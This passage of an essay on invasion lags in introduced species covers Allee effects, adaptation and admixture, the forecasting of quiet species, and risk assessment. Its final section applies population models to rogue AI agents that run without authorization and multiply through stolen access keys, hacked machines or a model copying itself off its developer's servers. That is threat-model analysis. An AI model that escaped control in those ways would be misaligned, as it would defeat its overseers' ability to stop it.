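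The quarantine records are less direct evidence than the traps, because officials decide when to list a county, and those decisions could follow their own cycle. The model also does not rule out other causes of a four-year cycle. Johnson and colleagues nevertheless conclude from it that managers could suppress large populations just behind the front, as well as destroying new colonies ahead of it, so that fewer moths leave to found colonies.

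### How far the results carry

Other invaders have much lower thresholds, or none that researchers could find. *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia* (2023) reports that common ragweed, another wind-pollinated plant, needed a group of at least 5 plants to reproduce successfully on river banks and 10 to 16 in most other habitats. Thresholds this low would hold back only the smallest founding groups.

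*Testing for ecological and genetic allee effect in the invasive shrub Senna didymobotrya* found no Allee effect from a lack of pollen in South Africa. The shrub can fertilize itself but needs insects to move the pollen. About 90% of stigmas, the flower parts that receive pollen, had pollen on them. Only 3% to 20% of flowers set fruit, but the rate was not significantly related to population size. Seedlings from small populations also grew about as well as those from large ones.

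For these studies, researchers need an invader whose range still has a sparsely populated edge, or one that breeds quickly in a box, and people trap the moth because it is an expensive pest. Because the species weren't chosen at random, the studies can't show what share of the lags in herbarium records came from Allee effects or slow adaptation. Nobody has measured growth at low density in a representative sample of introduced species.

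Even for the moth, the trap data cannot show whether an Allee effect or ordinary exponential growth caused the first lag, the 12 years or so after it escaped near Boston in 1869. The data come from a front hundreds of kilometres away and more than a century later.

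## Genetic evidence on adaptation and mixing

A few animals that arrive by ship may lack the genetic variation they need to adapt, unlike the flour beetles that adapted to corn flour. Their descendants could stay rare until a mutation or a later shipment supplies that variation. Geneticists have found many invaders that changed after they arrived. Such a change can explain the end of a lag only if it came before the spread, but most of the DNA comes from plants and animals collected long after the spread began.

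### How a small population acquires useful variation

Ten founders of a sexual species carry 20 copies of each gene. Suppose a variant that lets a plant flower in a shorter summer would help in the new region. If 5% of the copies in the source population are that variant, about 36% of such founding groups will lack it, and if 1% are, about 82% will. The usual measures of genetic diversity barely show this loss. Heterozygosity, the probability that two randomly drawn copies of a gene differ, falls by only 5% on average when ten individuals found a population.

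A mutation could supply the variant instead. Consider a simple asexual population that stays at N individuals. Each newborn has a probability u of carrying a new mutation that lets it leave a fraction s more offspring than the others. That gives N·u mutants per generation, but most of their lines die out by chance while they are still few. Each has only about a 2s probability of escaping this, so the mean wait for a successful mutation, in generations, is

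T = 1/(N·u·2s)

In a population of N = 1,000, with a mutation rate of u = 0.00001 and a selective advantage of s = 0.05, a mutant appears on average once every 100 generations. About one in ten spreads rather than dying out, so the average wait for a successful mutant is 1,000 generations. The mutation then takes about 90 more generations to reach half of the population. For an annual plant, the wait alone would be a thousand years, far longer than any lag in the herbarium records.

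At these rates, one successful mutation takes a million births on average, and a growing population produces most of its births late. Ten founders whose descendants increase by 5% a generation would reach a million births after about 175 generations, when the population would be nearly 50,000. New mutants survive better in a growing population, so the successful mutation would arrive slightly sooner, but the species would already be common by then. A population that can grow without the mutation is therefore likely to grow before the mutation arrives.

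A population adapts much faster when the helpful variant is already present. If 5% of a population of 1,000 carry the variant, chance is very unlikely to remove it, and selection of the same strength spreads it to half of the population in about 60 generations. New arrivals can also bring helpful variants. If a variant has a frequency of 5% in the source population, adding a second group of ten founders from that source cuts the probability that the new population lacks it from 36% to 13%. Founders from elsewhere may carry variants that the first source never had.

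### Purple loosestrife moves north

Purple loosestrife, *Lythrum salicaria*, is a Eurasian wetland plant that took a long time to spread in North America. Colautti and Barrett (2013), in *Rapid Adaptation to Climate Facilitates Range Expansion of an Invasive Plant*, date its establishment at ports in New York and Maryland to the mid-1700s. *Greater flowering and response to flooding in Lythrum virgatum than L. salicaria* dates the first introductions to the early 1800s and reports that the plant remained scarce in much of the continent until the mid-1900s. After the 1940s, it moved into central and northern Ontario, where the growing season is shorter.

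To test whether the northern plants had adapted, Colautti and Barrett grew loosestrife from six populations at three sites, spread over about 1,000 km between northern Virginia and Timmins in northern Ontario. Two populations came from the south, two from middle latitudes and two from the north. In the summer of 2007 they planted 204 seedlings at each site, two from each of 17 seed families per population. They then estimated how much fruit each plant produced over four seasons.

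At each site, the plants from the most similar latitude did best, according to the University of Toronto's *Invasive plant thrives by adapting quickly to local climates*. Earlier work by the same team had shown that northern plants flower about 20 days sooner than southern ones grown beside them, and at half the size. Flowering early helped at Timmins, where late-flowering plants met frost and a shortage of pollinators. According to the university, it increased seed production there more than thirtyfold. In the south, plants that flowered early grew less, and Colautti and Barrett found that early flowering reduced reproduction there by a factor of three.

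Because the plants shared soil and weather at each site, these differences must be largely inherited. The seeds came straight from the field, so the mothers' condition could have played some part, but probably a small one, because loosestrife seeds are about 2 mm long and contain very little stored food. With only two populations from each region, the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

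Colautti and Barrett argue that the differences between Ontario and Maryland plants evolved in North America, rather than arriving with plants that gardeners or ships brought from northern Europe to Ontario and from southern Europe to Maryland. They point out that the American plants form a single genetic cluster, whereas separate introductions should have made the plants in each region resemble those from a different part of Europe. Flowering time also changes gradually with latitude, without the regional jumps that separate lineages would produce.

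The dates fit adaptation during the northward spread much better than adaptation before it. Early flowering helps where summers are short but is a disadvantage farther south, so it can explain how loosestrife came to thrive in northern Ontario but not why it stayed scarce farther south for a century or more. Robeck and colleagues could not rule out evolution as a reason many plants appear in colder places after their lags end, and loosestrife shows that evolution can help a plant occupy such places once it has started to spread.

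Wu and Colautti (2021), in *Evidence for continent-wide convergent evolution and stasis throughout 150 years*, examined 3,429 pressed loosestrife plants collected from 1866 to 2016. They scored each plant's development from 0 (all buds) to 1 (all fruits) by measuring how much of its flowering stem carried buds, open flowers or fruits, since loosestrife blooms from the bottom of the stem upwards. They then used weather records to work out how much warmth above 8°C each plant had received that year before it was picked. A plant that was further along than the warmth would predict probably had genes for fast development.

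In recent specimens from eastern North America, this estimate changed with latitude much as flowering time did in the three real gardens. The correlation was −0.70, with a wide margin of error, compared with −0.77 to −0.87 in the gardens. Wu and Colautti then estimated when loosestrife had reached each area and grouped the specimens by the age of the local population. In the youngest populations, the length of the growing season was almost unrelated to how fast the plants developed. The relationship strengthened with population age for about a century and then levelled off. In the East, the Midwest and the West, plants developed faster where seasons were shorter, a pattern that chance alone would be unlikely to produce three times.

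So loosestrife first established in new areas and adapted to their seasons afterwards. The populations' ages are estimated from first records, so if people overlooked the plant for decades, the populations were older than they seem and adaptation took even longer. The levelling off is less certain. Loosestrife reached the Midwest around 1900 and the West in the 1920s, so nearly all populations older than 120 years must be near the East Coast, and conditions there may partly explain the levelling off. Still, a limit to adaptation would not be surprising, because a plant that flowers earlier has less time to grow. *Evolutionary constraints on adaptive evolution during range expansion in an invasive plant* (Colautti, Eckert and Barrett, 2010) examined this trade-off, which makes further adaptation difficult.

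### Ragweed that changed at home

Common ragweed, a North American plant and a major cause of hay fever, has invaded Europe and Australia. *Rapid Parallel Adaptation in Distinct Invasions of Ambrosia Artemisiifolia* (2025) compares more than 400 whole genomes from the three continents. The two invasions had different sources and different changes in population size, yet many of the same parts of the genome show signs of selection in both. These include 37 large blocks of DNA that together make up almost 20% of the genome. Many of the blocks are associated with traits such as plant size and flowering time. All 37 already existed as variation in North America, so adaptation did not have to wait for new mutations.

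Old specimens also show change within Europe. *Large haploblocks underlie rapid adaptation in the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia* uses 985 images of pressed ragweed from a collection dating back to 1830. In northern Europe, recently collected plants were more likely to be flowering than those collected earlier. Warmer summers could explain some of this, but experiments that grew ragweed from different places side by side also show that northern plants have evolved to flower earlier.

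Some of the important changes may have happened before ragweed left North America. *The utility of herbarium collections for genetic monitoring* (2026) describes work by Martin and colleagues, who sequenced specimens going back more than 140 years. As farmland expanded in North America, types of ragweed suited to disturbed ground became more widespread and populations became more alike. Martin and colleagues speculate that these types founded some of the most aggressive European populations. If they are right, the plants that arrived later were better invaders than the earlier ones, and a lag in Europe could have ended when the later plants arrived, without any evolution there.

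The events happened in the right order for a genetic explanation, but the last step is still a guess. More grain and ships left North America in the same period, so Europe also received more seeds of every kind.

### Anoles from several parts of Cuba

The brown anole, the Cuban lizard that Hawks mentions, is the standard example of admixture in an invasion. It appeared in the Florida Keys in the late nineteenth century but spread through much of the state only from about the 1940s. Kolbe, Glor and colleagues (2004), in *Genetic variation increases during biological invasion by a Cuban lizard*, compared the DNA of Florida lizards with that of lizards from across the native range. They concluded that the species had been introduced to Florida at least eight times. These introductions brought together lizards from separate parts of Cuba, and a typical Florida population had much more genetic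 variation than a typical native one. Florida in turn supplied lizards to newer invasions elsewhere in the world.

The later introductions and the faster spread fall in roughly the same period, as they would if admixture caused the faster spread. But a new shipment adds lizards as well as genes, and may land them at a port they had not yet reached. Eight founding colonies would cover Florida sooner than one even if all the lizards were genetically identical. Kolbe and colleagues measured genetic variation, not survival or reproduction, so their results can't show that mixed lizards did better than unmixed ones. Florida may also have become the source of later invasions simply because it had many lizards and a lot of shipping.

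### Seventy years of ladybird releases

People released harlequin ladybirds for decades before the species spread. Entomologists began releasing this Asian beetle in North America in 1916 to control aphids, but the first lasting wild population turned up only in 1988, in Louisiana. Growers in Europe released it from the 1980s, and it began to spread widely there around 2000. If the early releases all died out, the delay fell between introduction and establishment, and no small wild population persisted unnoticed until it adapted.

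Lombaert, Guillemaud and colleagues (2010) reconstructed the beetle's invasion routes in *Bridgehead effect in the worldwide invasion of the biocontrol harlequin ladybird*. They simulated many possible histories and kept those that best reproduced the genetic differences between present populations. In the best-supported history, beetles from Asia founded separate populations in eastern and western North America, and the eastern population then became the source of the invasions in Europe, South America and Africa. In Europe, the invading beetles also interbred with the strain that growers had been releasing.

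The beetle invaded South America and Africa from the same American source without mixing with that strain, so mixing cannot have been necessary for it to spread. The European delay seems to have ended when beetles arrived from a population that was already spreading elsewhere. This does not explain why the eastern American population was so successful.

One possibility is that the invasive ladybird had lost harmful mutations. Many such mutations do damage only when an individual inherits a copy from both parents, which happens most often when relatives mate. In a very small population, chance can make harmful mutations common. In a moderately small one, inbreeding exposes them while selection is still strong enough to remove them. Facon, Hufbauer and colleagues (2011), in *Inbreeding depression is purged in the invasive insect Harmonia axyridis*, found evidence that the invasive populations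 had gone through a moderate reduction in size. When the researchers mated close relatives, inbreeding harmed the native beetles but hardly affected the invasive ones.

A beetle that tolerates inbreeding should be better at founding colonies from a few individuals, which could help explain its spread. This also means that a small founding population can be an advantage, contrary to what the argument for admixture assumes. But the invasive beetles came from populations that had already spread, so the harmful mutations may have disappeared either in the original founding group or later, as small groups founded new colonies.

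Researchers can test directly whether mixing helps by crossing populations. Facon, Crespin and colleagues (2011, *Can things get worse when an invasive species hybridizes?*) crossed invasive French ladybirds with a flightless strain still sold for pest control. The flightless trait appears only in beetles with two copies of a mutation, so the hybrids could fly. They also developed faster and grew larger than the invasive beetles. Admixture can therefore improve traits that plausibly matter, although a laboratory advantage in hybrids may fade in later generations as their genes are reshuffled. The invasion of France was already under way, so the crosses can't show that it began with such a mixture.

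### A hidden reed and a new cordgrass

Common reed has grown in North America for thousands of years, but in the twentieth century it began to take over marshes where it had been a minor plant. In *Cryptic invasion by a non-native genotype of the common reed, Phragmites australis, into North America*, Saltonstall (2002) traced this spread to a lineage from outside the continent by comparing DNA from herbarium specimens collected before 1910 with DNA from modern plants. The lineage was rare among the old specimens but had since become widespread and had replaced native types in New England.

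The reeds that spread were mostly not descendants of the reeds that had been there before, so the native plant's long history before the spread was not a lag. It would have looked like one to anyone tracking the species by its appearance, who would have seen a native plant stay limited in extent for thousands of years and then suddenly spread. The foreign lineage may have had its own, shorter lag. Saltonstall thought it probably reached Atlantic ports early in the nineteenth century, several generations before people noticed a problem. The specimens show which reeds spread but not why they took so long, and changes to the marshes could have helped them.

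The order of events is much clearer in *Spartina anglica*, the common cordgrass. Ships probably brought *Spartina alterniflora*, the grass that later invaded Willapa Bay, to the south coast of England early in the nineteenth century. There it crossed with the native *Spartina maritima*. The hybrid, which botanists collected in 1870, was sterile because chromosomes have to pair up before a plant can make pollen or eggs, and those of the two parent species matched poorly. By the early 1890s a fertile form had appeared in which every chromosome had doubled, giving each an exact partner. This new species spread quickly along the British coast, and people planted it in many other countries to stabilize mudflats.

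Hybridization and chromosome doubling both came before the spread. The doubling made the hybrid fertile, whereas the sterile form could spread only by growing sideways or from broken pieces. Few other invasions offer such good evidence that a genetic change ended a delay. But fertility was not always enough, since the same fertile species stayed scarce on Sylt until, it seems, the springs grew warmer. Deliberate planting also contributed to its rapid spread elsewhere.

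### Does mixing cause the spread?

In *How important is intraspecific genetic admixture to the success of colonising populations?*, Rius and Darling (2014) point out that admixture may be only a by-product of repeated introductions. Busy trade brings a species in often and from many places, which also gives it more founders, more landing sites and more chances to arrive in a good year. The most successful invaders will then tend to be mixed even if mixing has no effect on them.

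Giant ragweed in South Korea shows how closely spread and genetic mixing go together. Choi, Son and Lee (2026), in *Repeated Introductions and Anthropogenic Dispersal Fuel the Regional Expansion of Ambrosia trifida*, studied 419 plants from 35 Korean populations and 59 from North America. They found support for several introductions from genetically distinct sources within about the past 70 years. The Korean populations were genetically diverse but differed little from place to place, which fits extensive transport by people. If vehicles and goods carry seeds around the country, they both spread the plant and mix its populations, so spread and mixing will occur together whether or not either causes the other.

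Mixing can also do harm. A population adapted to its surroundings has combinations of genes that work well there, and crossing it with plants or animals from elsewhere can break these up. The offspring may then do worse than either parent, which geneticists call outbreeding depression.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Genetic Changes Reveal*, looked for such effects in *Amaranthus palmeri*, a weed whose seeds have arrived in China with imported soybeans since 1985. The seeds come from the United States, Brazil and Argentina. The researchers compared nine sites: one where the plant was only casual, two where it had naturalized, three where it was invasive and three it had reached by spreading further. They used chloroplast DNA, which these plants inherit from the mother, to trace maternal lines, and 12 markers from the rest of the genome to estimate how much mixing had occurred.

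South American maternal lines appeared only at the casual site. Some plants elsewhere had inherited South American genes, presumably through pollen. The estimated South American share fell from 34% at naturalized sites to 19% at invasive sites and 3% at the sites the plant had reached last. Cao and colleagues conclude that mixing between North and South American lineages did not drive the invasion and may have been a disadvantage. In preliminary crosses, South American females produced few seeds with North American males.

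However, the study compared nine separate sites rather than following one population over time. The weed grows mainly near grain facilities that still receive foreign seeds. Naturalized populations may have more South American ancestry because new seeds keep arriving, while plants at more distant sites descend from whichever seeds happened to travel there. The share of South American genes could therefore fall without selection against them. The 34% is also hard to reconcile with another analysis in the same study, which placed all the established populations in the North American genetic cluster.

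Cao and colleagues suggest that crosses among North American populations helped instead, because more than half of the plants at the established sites seemed to have parents from different American sources. But the four American source populations were genetically almost identical, and with 12 markers it must be difficult to tell which of them a plant's parents came from. The study is stronger evidence that mixing between continents was unnecessary than that mixing within North America was important.

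### Invaders with little variation

Some species spread without much genetic variation. Dlugosch and Parker reviewed 80 introduced species in *Founding events in species invasions* (2008) and found that introduced populations usually had less variation than native ones, although the loss was mostly moderate. Large gains like the brown anole's were rare.

The nest fly *Philornis downsi* has spread to 11 of the 13 main Galápagos islands, although it probably descends from a small founding group or a few introductions. Dudaniec and colleagues examined eight genetic markers in 158 unrelated flies from three of the islands and found only three to five variants of each marker, along with genetic signs of a recent sharp reduction in population size. Canada goldenrod has relatively little genetic diversity in Europe, yet *Population genetics and adaptation to climate along elevation gradients* reports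 that it has adapted to local climates there to some degree, even though genes move extensively between its populations.

A species can have useful variation despite low diversity in such markers. Most markers have no effect on survival, and a trait like flowering time depends on many genes, so a small founding group can lose rare variants and still have enough variation for selection to act on. These cases do show that an invader can spread without first regaining its lost diversity.

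### Getting the order of events right

Testing whether a genetic change ended a lag requires DNA from before, during and after it. Herbarium specimens can provide this for plants. *Using herbarium collections to study genetic responses to global change* describes how researchers can either group specimens from the same place and period into a past population, or treat each specimen separately and plot its genetic variation against the year of collection. If plants of mixed ancestry were already common decades before a species spread, or became common only decades afterwards, mixing probably did not trigger the spread.

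A collection holds few specimens of a rare plant, sometimes only one from several decades, and one plant cannot show how genetically varied its population was. The collection could also lack specimens from a group that had already mixed.

Researchers can also sample a species before it spreads. Garlic mustard, a serious weed of North American woodland, was first seen in South Korea in 2012 and still grows in only a few places there. Choi, Son and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling a potential threat to forest ecosystems*, sampled six Korean populations and found about as much genetic diversity as in two French ones. They consider the plant to be in a lag phase. Ten years is a short time to judge that from, and the French comparison rests on only nine plants, all from Paris. But if the diversity estimate is roughly right, low genetic variation is not keeping the plant rare.

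The Korean garlic mustard plants fall into three genetic groups that have hardly mixed. Two populations less than a kilometre apart belong to different groups and have different numbers of chromosomes, 36 and 42, which may make it hard for them to interbreed. The species also mostly fertilizes itself. If it starts to spread while the groups are still separate, admixture cannot have triggered the spread. If the groups merge first, researchers will have samples from before the merger, which nobody had for the anole or the ladybird.

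## What a quiet population tells us about its future

Saying that garlic mustard in Korea is in a lag phase predicts that it will spread, because a quiet period is a lag only if the species later spreads. If it never does, it will have been a rare plant, and the two cases look alike until the spread begins.

Coutts, Helmstedt and Bennett (2018), in *Invasion lags*, tested how well such forecasts can work. They simulated a population spreading over a fragmented landscape and ended its lag with a sudden change in how the species dispersed. Because they made the change themselves, they knew when and why the lag ended, which ecologists rarely know about a real invasion. Even so, they could barely predict lags. They also found a considerable risk of naming the wrong cause when inferring it from the shape of the invasion curve and a coincidence in timing.

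The poor forecasts were to be expected, because the change in dispersal came from outside and earlier counts couldn't have contained any sign of it. The simulation doesn't test whether lags caused by an Allee effect are easier to predict.

The false attributions matter more for case histories, many of which infer the cause of an outbreak from timing. Suppose an ecologist would accept any of five kinds of event, such as an unusual summer or a new road, as a trigger if it happened in the three years before an outbreak. If each kind occurs at random about once every 20 years, there is a 53% chance that at least one happens in those three years. Coutts and colleagues suggest that such explanations may mislead people into thinking they can predict lags.

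### The chance that a quiet species will spread

It may be possible to estimate how many quiet species will spread, even if nobody can say which ones. Studies of past invasions give the share of successful invaders that had a lag. But a manager looking at a quiet species needs the probability that it will spread, which can be far lower.

Here is an illustration with invented round numbers, apart from two figures close to those of Robeck and colleagues. Suppose 10% of introduced species would ever spread, 35% of those have a lag first, and the lags are exponentially distributed with a mean of 40 years. Exponentially distributed means that a lagging species has the same chance of starting to spread each year, here about 2.5%, however long it has already waited. The probability that a species quiet for t years will still spread is then

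P = 0.035·e^(−t/40) / (0.90 + 0.035·e^(−t/40))

where 0.035 is 10% of 35%. This gives 3.7% just after introduction, 2.9% after 10 years, 1.1% after 50 and 0.3% after 100. The first figure is well below 10% because most of the species that spread do so at once and are never quiet.

Out of 1,000 introduced species, 900 never spread, 65 spread immediately and 35 spread after a lag. After 50 years, 25 of the 35 lags have ended. Of the 910 species that are still quiet, only 10 will spread, or about 11 per 1,000. An ecologist who studied only the 90 invaders at that point would find that more than a quarter of them had been quiet at first, and might wrongly conclude that quiet species are dangerous.

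In UC Davis' *Invasive Plant Time Bombs*, Mohsen Mesgaran, one of the researchers on the nine-region study, calls the dormant phase "just the calm before the storm". That is true of the plants whose lags the study measured, because its method detects a lag only after it has ended. It doesn't follow that a plant that is quiet today will spread.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of introduced species would ever spread. If 1% would, the chance that a species will still spread after 50 quiet years is 0.1%, and if 30% would, it is 4%. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung likewise found that in Australia's system for screening plant imports, the probability that a plant with a given score is a weed depends strongly on how common weeds are among introduced plants.

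### When an absence counts as evidence

The lack of spread is evidence only so far as a species that was going to spread would already have done so, and somebody would have noticed. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × q

where q is the probability that a species that spreads sooner or later would still look quiet now. In the example, the odds at introduction are 10 to 90, or 0.11. After 50 years q is 0.35·e^(−50/40), about 0.1, so the odds fall to 0.011. If q is close to 1, the quiet years have taught us almost nothing, however many there were. The rule holds for anything that might multiply, including AI agents.

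Small changes in the assumptions alter q considerably. The table gives the chance that a species recorded as quiet will spread, or is already spreading unnoticed. Each row after the first changes one of the example's assumptions.

| Assumption | 10 years quiet | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential lags with a mean of 40 years | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| No lag shorter than 20 years, same mean | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
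| Longer tail, same mean | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Exponential lags with a mean of 150 years | 3.5% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| One spreading species in five goes unnoticed | 4.4% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

A tree that takes 20 years to set seed can't spread before then, so its first two quiet decades are no evidence that it won't spread later. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* models the wait between introduction and naturalization with a hazard function, which gives the chance that a species naturalizes in a particular year if it has not done so before. It argues on theoretical grounds that these waits should cluster around a peak, whereas in an exponential distribution the shortest waits are the most common. If lags before spread also have a peak, quiet early years are weaker evidence that a species won't spread than the exponential formula implies, and quiet years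 after the peak are stronger evidence.

A long tail in the distribution of lags raises the risk from a quiet species less than one might expect. In the table's version, the fraction of lags still running after t years is (40/(40 + t))². Keeping the mean at 40 years requires more very short lags as well as more very long ones, so for the first century a quiet species is slightly less likely to spread later than in the exponential case. After 200 years, the chance that it will still spread is about four times the exponential figure, and the few species that will spread have another 240 years to wait on average, compared with 40.

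The longest known lags don't settle whether real lags have such a tail. UC Davis lists the longest in each region, and these range from 48 years on New Zealand's North Island to 320 years for the sycamore in Britain. If 2,000 lags followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 years, the longest would be about 330 years on average, so the sycamore's lag would not be unusual even if its early records were reliable.

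A mistake about the mean would matter more. The 40-year average includes only lags that have ended, not those still running. If the true mean were 150 years, a century without spread would reduce the chance only from 3.7% to 2.0%.

When detection is poor, the main danger is spread that surveys have missed. Suppose surveys miss one in five spreading species. After 50 years, 28 of the original 1,000 species would look quiet but be a threat. Of these, 10 would not have started spreading and 18 would already be spreading. Better surveys would immediately lower the chance that a quiet-looking species is a threat, but waiting longer hardly helps, because that chance never falls much below 2%.

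Survey findings also have to be reported, which takes time. The Wildlife Society's *Are biological invasions slowing down* describes research by Kelsey Brock and her collaborators, who modelled delays between a sighting and its publication and examined two datasets of invasive species in Hawaii. Recent invasions can look rarer in published databases than they are because many new records have not yet been published. A species that seems to have gone quiet in the last few years may just have a backlog of unpublished records.

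### Changed conditions and new arrivals

The example treats whether a species will spread as fixed, but a sleeper population can start to spread when its surroundings change. Suppose a warmer climate allows 2% of the species that would otherwise have stayed quiet to spread. Among 1,000 species quiet for 50 years, that adds about 20 to the original 11. The 50 quiet years are no evidence that those 20 would stay quiet in a warmer climate, because the conditions they needed did not exist during that time. Since they share the climate, they may also all start to spread within a few years of one another.

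New arrivals also weaken the evidence. A second shipment can bring a pollinator, a useful genetic variant or enough individuals to pass an Allee threshold. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* predicts that more planting will make a species naturalize sooner. If a nursery sold a few dozen shrubs a year for half a century and now sells thousands, the old record is a poor guide to what will happen next.

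Growing trade also means that most introduced species have had little time to show whether they will spread. Ecologists call the species that are already present and will naturalize later an invasion debt. If the number of introductions doubles every 20 years, half of all introduced species arrived in the last 20. With the example's other assumptions unchanged, about 22 in every 1,000 quiet species would still go on to spread, twice as many as among species that have all been quiet for 50 years.

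### How risk assessors handle lags

According to Mesgaran, most models that assess whether a species will become invasive ignore lags. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) includes them in some of its assessments. In *Risk assessment of Phlyctinus callosus for the EU*, Bragard, Baptista and colleagues (2024) assessed a flightless South African weevil that damages apples and grapes. They found no record of inspectors intercepting it in the EU, though some interceptions might have been logged only as "beetle" or "weevil". They estimated that imports, mostly of table grapes, would start a lasting population once every 1.3 years under the broadest definition of a suitable climate and once every 11.9 years under the narrowest.

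They assumed that each such population would start small, perhaps with an Allee effect, and would need time to build up before it could colonize neighbouring plants. No data existed on how long this takes, so a group of experts considered the weevil's lifespan, survival and one or two generations a year, then agreed on five points of a probability distribution. Their median estimate of the lag was 4 years, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 8.7. After that, the weevil would advance about 15.5 metres a year within an orchard or vineyard.

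This lag includes only the time a population needs to build up, not the possibility that the weevil stays rare for 30 years and then spreads because something changes. The assessment's horizon was also only ten years, which is exactly where the experts' distribution reaches its 99th percentile. Their estimate is reasonable for planning over a decade, but it is not evidence that long lags are unlikely in weevils.

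The lag still makes a large difference. A population that established in the first year, lagged for four years and then advanced at the median rate would have moved about 90 metres by the end of the decade. The weevil hides by day, and its damage resembles that of weevils already in Europe, so growers might well not notice it. If so, ten years without a report would be weak evidence that it had failed to establish.

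*Pest risk assessment of African Leucinodes species for the European Union*, another EFSA assessment, uses the same simplified curve of a lag followed by spread at a constant rate. Its panel took the length of the lag and the rate of spread from an earlier assessment of a related Asian moth, which had relied on evidence from one of the African species. Borrowing is sensible when there is nothing better, but agreement between the two assessments would not independently support either number.

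Another approach is to keep the lag from lowering the estimated rate of spread. *Leveraging sequential least-cost modelling to uncover multiple introductions* reports Sandvik's argument that managers should judge a species by its highest realistic rate of expansion in any phase. If a range grows by 0.1 km a year for 40 years and then by 5 km a year for 10, the average is about 1.1 km a year, which describes neither period. Sandvik would use 5 km a year instead. This works only for species that have already spread fast, though the rate could come from a fast phase in another country.

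Economists need to know how long the lag lasts because they discount future damage, counting a loss in 50 years as less than the same loss today. In *Benefits of invasion prevention*, Epanchin-Niell and Liebhold (2015) calculated total damage from the moment a species establishes. They found that, other things equal, species with short lags do the most damage, so keeping them out is worth the most.

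The hemlock woolly adelgid, a sap-sucking insect that attacks hemlock trees, shows how much a lag can change the estimated cost of an invasion. In an article for Resources, Epanchin-Niell describes a lag of six decades before it spread in the eastern United States. The estimated loss in property values is less than $4 million if counted from the insect's introduction, but $21 million if counted from when people first noticed damage. The same trees die in both cases, and a discount rate of 3% a year over 60 years would account for almost all of the difference.

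However, lags explain little of the difference between pests. The estimates are about $250 million for the gypsy moth and $15 billion for the emerald ash borer. They differ mainly because of how much harm each insect does where it occurs and how fast it spreads. Epanchin-Niell calls all of these figures back-of-the-envelope calculations.

The economic result also concerns species that have not arrived yet. A manager who finds an adelgid population 59 years into a 60-year lag can't discount the damage by six decades, because the damage starts next year. The 2015 paper says many features of an invasion's timing can be predicted for new invaders, but Epanchin-Niell's article describes lags in particular as difficult to predict, which agrees with the simulations by Coutts and colleagues.

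### The argument over precaution

If forecasts are this poor, one response is the strict precautionary principle that Crooks recommends. Under it, managers assume that any invader could cause harm and that long periods of consistent behaviour are a poor guide to its future. Coutts and colleagues likewise call precaution the only sound approach for most alien species.

This advice is easiest to follow before a species arrives. In Larkin's Midwestern data, people deliberately introduced 85% of the plants whose route of arrival is known, mainly as ornamentals, so somebody could have decided against them. The main cost is lost trade. *Considerations for developing and implementing a safe list for alien taxa* recommends keeping harmful species off lists of those that dealers may sell freely, even if this excludes some harmless ones and the industry loses revenue. Its reason is that listing a species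 promotes it and probably increases trade in it. A good local record is therefore a weak argument for listing a plant, because wider planting would change the conditions under which it stayed quiet.

More than 368 foreign plant-eating insects have become established in North American forests, parks and orchards, according to Holmes (2010), and most of the non-native forest insects have turned out to be harmless. Trying to remove every species already present as a precaution would be expensive, and most of the money would go toward removing insects that do little harm.

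Screening could narrow the list, but it produces many false alarms when future invaders are rare. Suppose a test flags 90% of future invaders and wrongly flags 10% of harmless species. Among the 1,000 new introductions in the earlier example, it would flag 90 future invaders and 90 harmless species, so half of its warnings would be right. Among 1,000 species that have been quiet for 50 years, it would flag about 10 future invaders and 99 harmless species, so only about 9% of its warnings would be right.

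*Weed risk assessment*, a review of tests that predict which plants will become weeds, concludes that the tests are usually not accurate enough given how rare weeds are, even after accounting for the costs and benefits of the decisions. Lonsdale (2010) adds that assessing a plant with no history as a weed elsewhere requires knowing what triggers a species to become invasive, which ecologists still do not understand. Gordon, Flory and colleagues defend the tests against similar criticism in *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management*.

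The test's usefulness depends on what happens to a flagged species. Its flags are wrong ten times out of eleven, which is too often to justify destroying a valuable crop. But the test is quite good for deciding where to send surveyors, because it cuts 1,000 species to 109 and misses only about one of the 11 that matter.

Governments are more likely to act too late than too early. Ahmed (2021) notes that budgets are limited, invaders are numerous, and lags delay the visible harm that would justify spending. Cuthbert, a researcher quoted in *Invasive species prevention could save trillions*, says it is hard to persuade decision-makers to invest in something that is not yet a problem. His team found that most of the money, $73 billion, went to control or eradication after damage had begun. Crooks's principle is a useful correction to that habit, even if nobody could afford to apply it to every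 species.

Whether removing a quiet population is worthwhile depends on how much damage it might do. Suppose removal costs $100,000 and always works, and the species has been quiet for 50 years and has a 1.1% chance of spreading, as in the example. With a mean further wait of 40 years and a discount rate of 3%, removal pays if an invasion would cause at least $20 million of damage, valued at the time the spread begins. A pest like the adelgid would barely reach that. Removing all 1,000 such species would cost $100 million and prevent about 11 invasions. If all 11 were like the adelgid, the programme would roughly break even, but if even one were like the emerald ash borer, preventing it would save many times the programme's cost.

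## Population models applied to AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code or logging in to a server. A rogue AI population is a set of agents that run without authorization and can add more agents to the set. Like an introduced species, it grows only while additions exceed losses, so the equations of population ecology can describe it. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, build such a model and find that cooperating agents face an Allee threshold. They call the model a toy theory. It offers definitions and a list of things to measure, but they don't claim it predicts numbers for real systems.

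### Additions and losses

Crawley and Tanaka call each member of the population a unit. A unit is an active AI system, including its model, tools and computing budget, that can help add more units. A stolen copy of a model on a disk does not count until it is running and can help add units. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system.

New units can come from stolen access keys to a commercial model, from hacked computers running a model that anyone can download, or from a model that copies itself off its developer's servers. Existing agents can also join the population. Units disappear when their computing budget runs out, they lose access, or somebody shuts them down.

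The model divides time into intervals of length τ, the average duration of an attempt to add units. In each interval the population loses a fraction μ of its units. If every unit makes its own attempt, succeeds with probability q and then adds κ units on average, the population changes as

τ·dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

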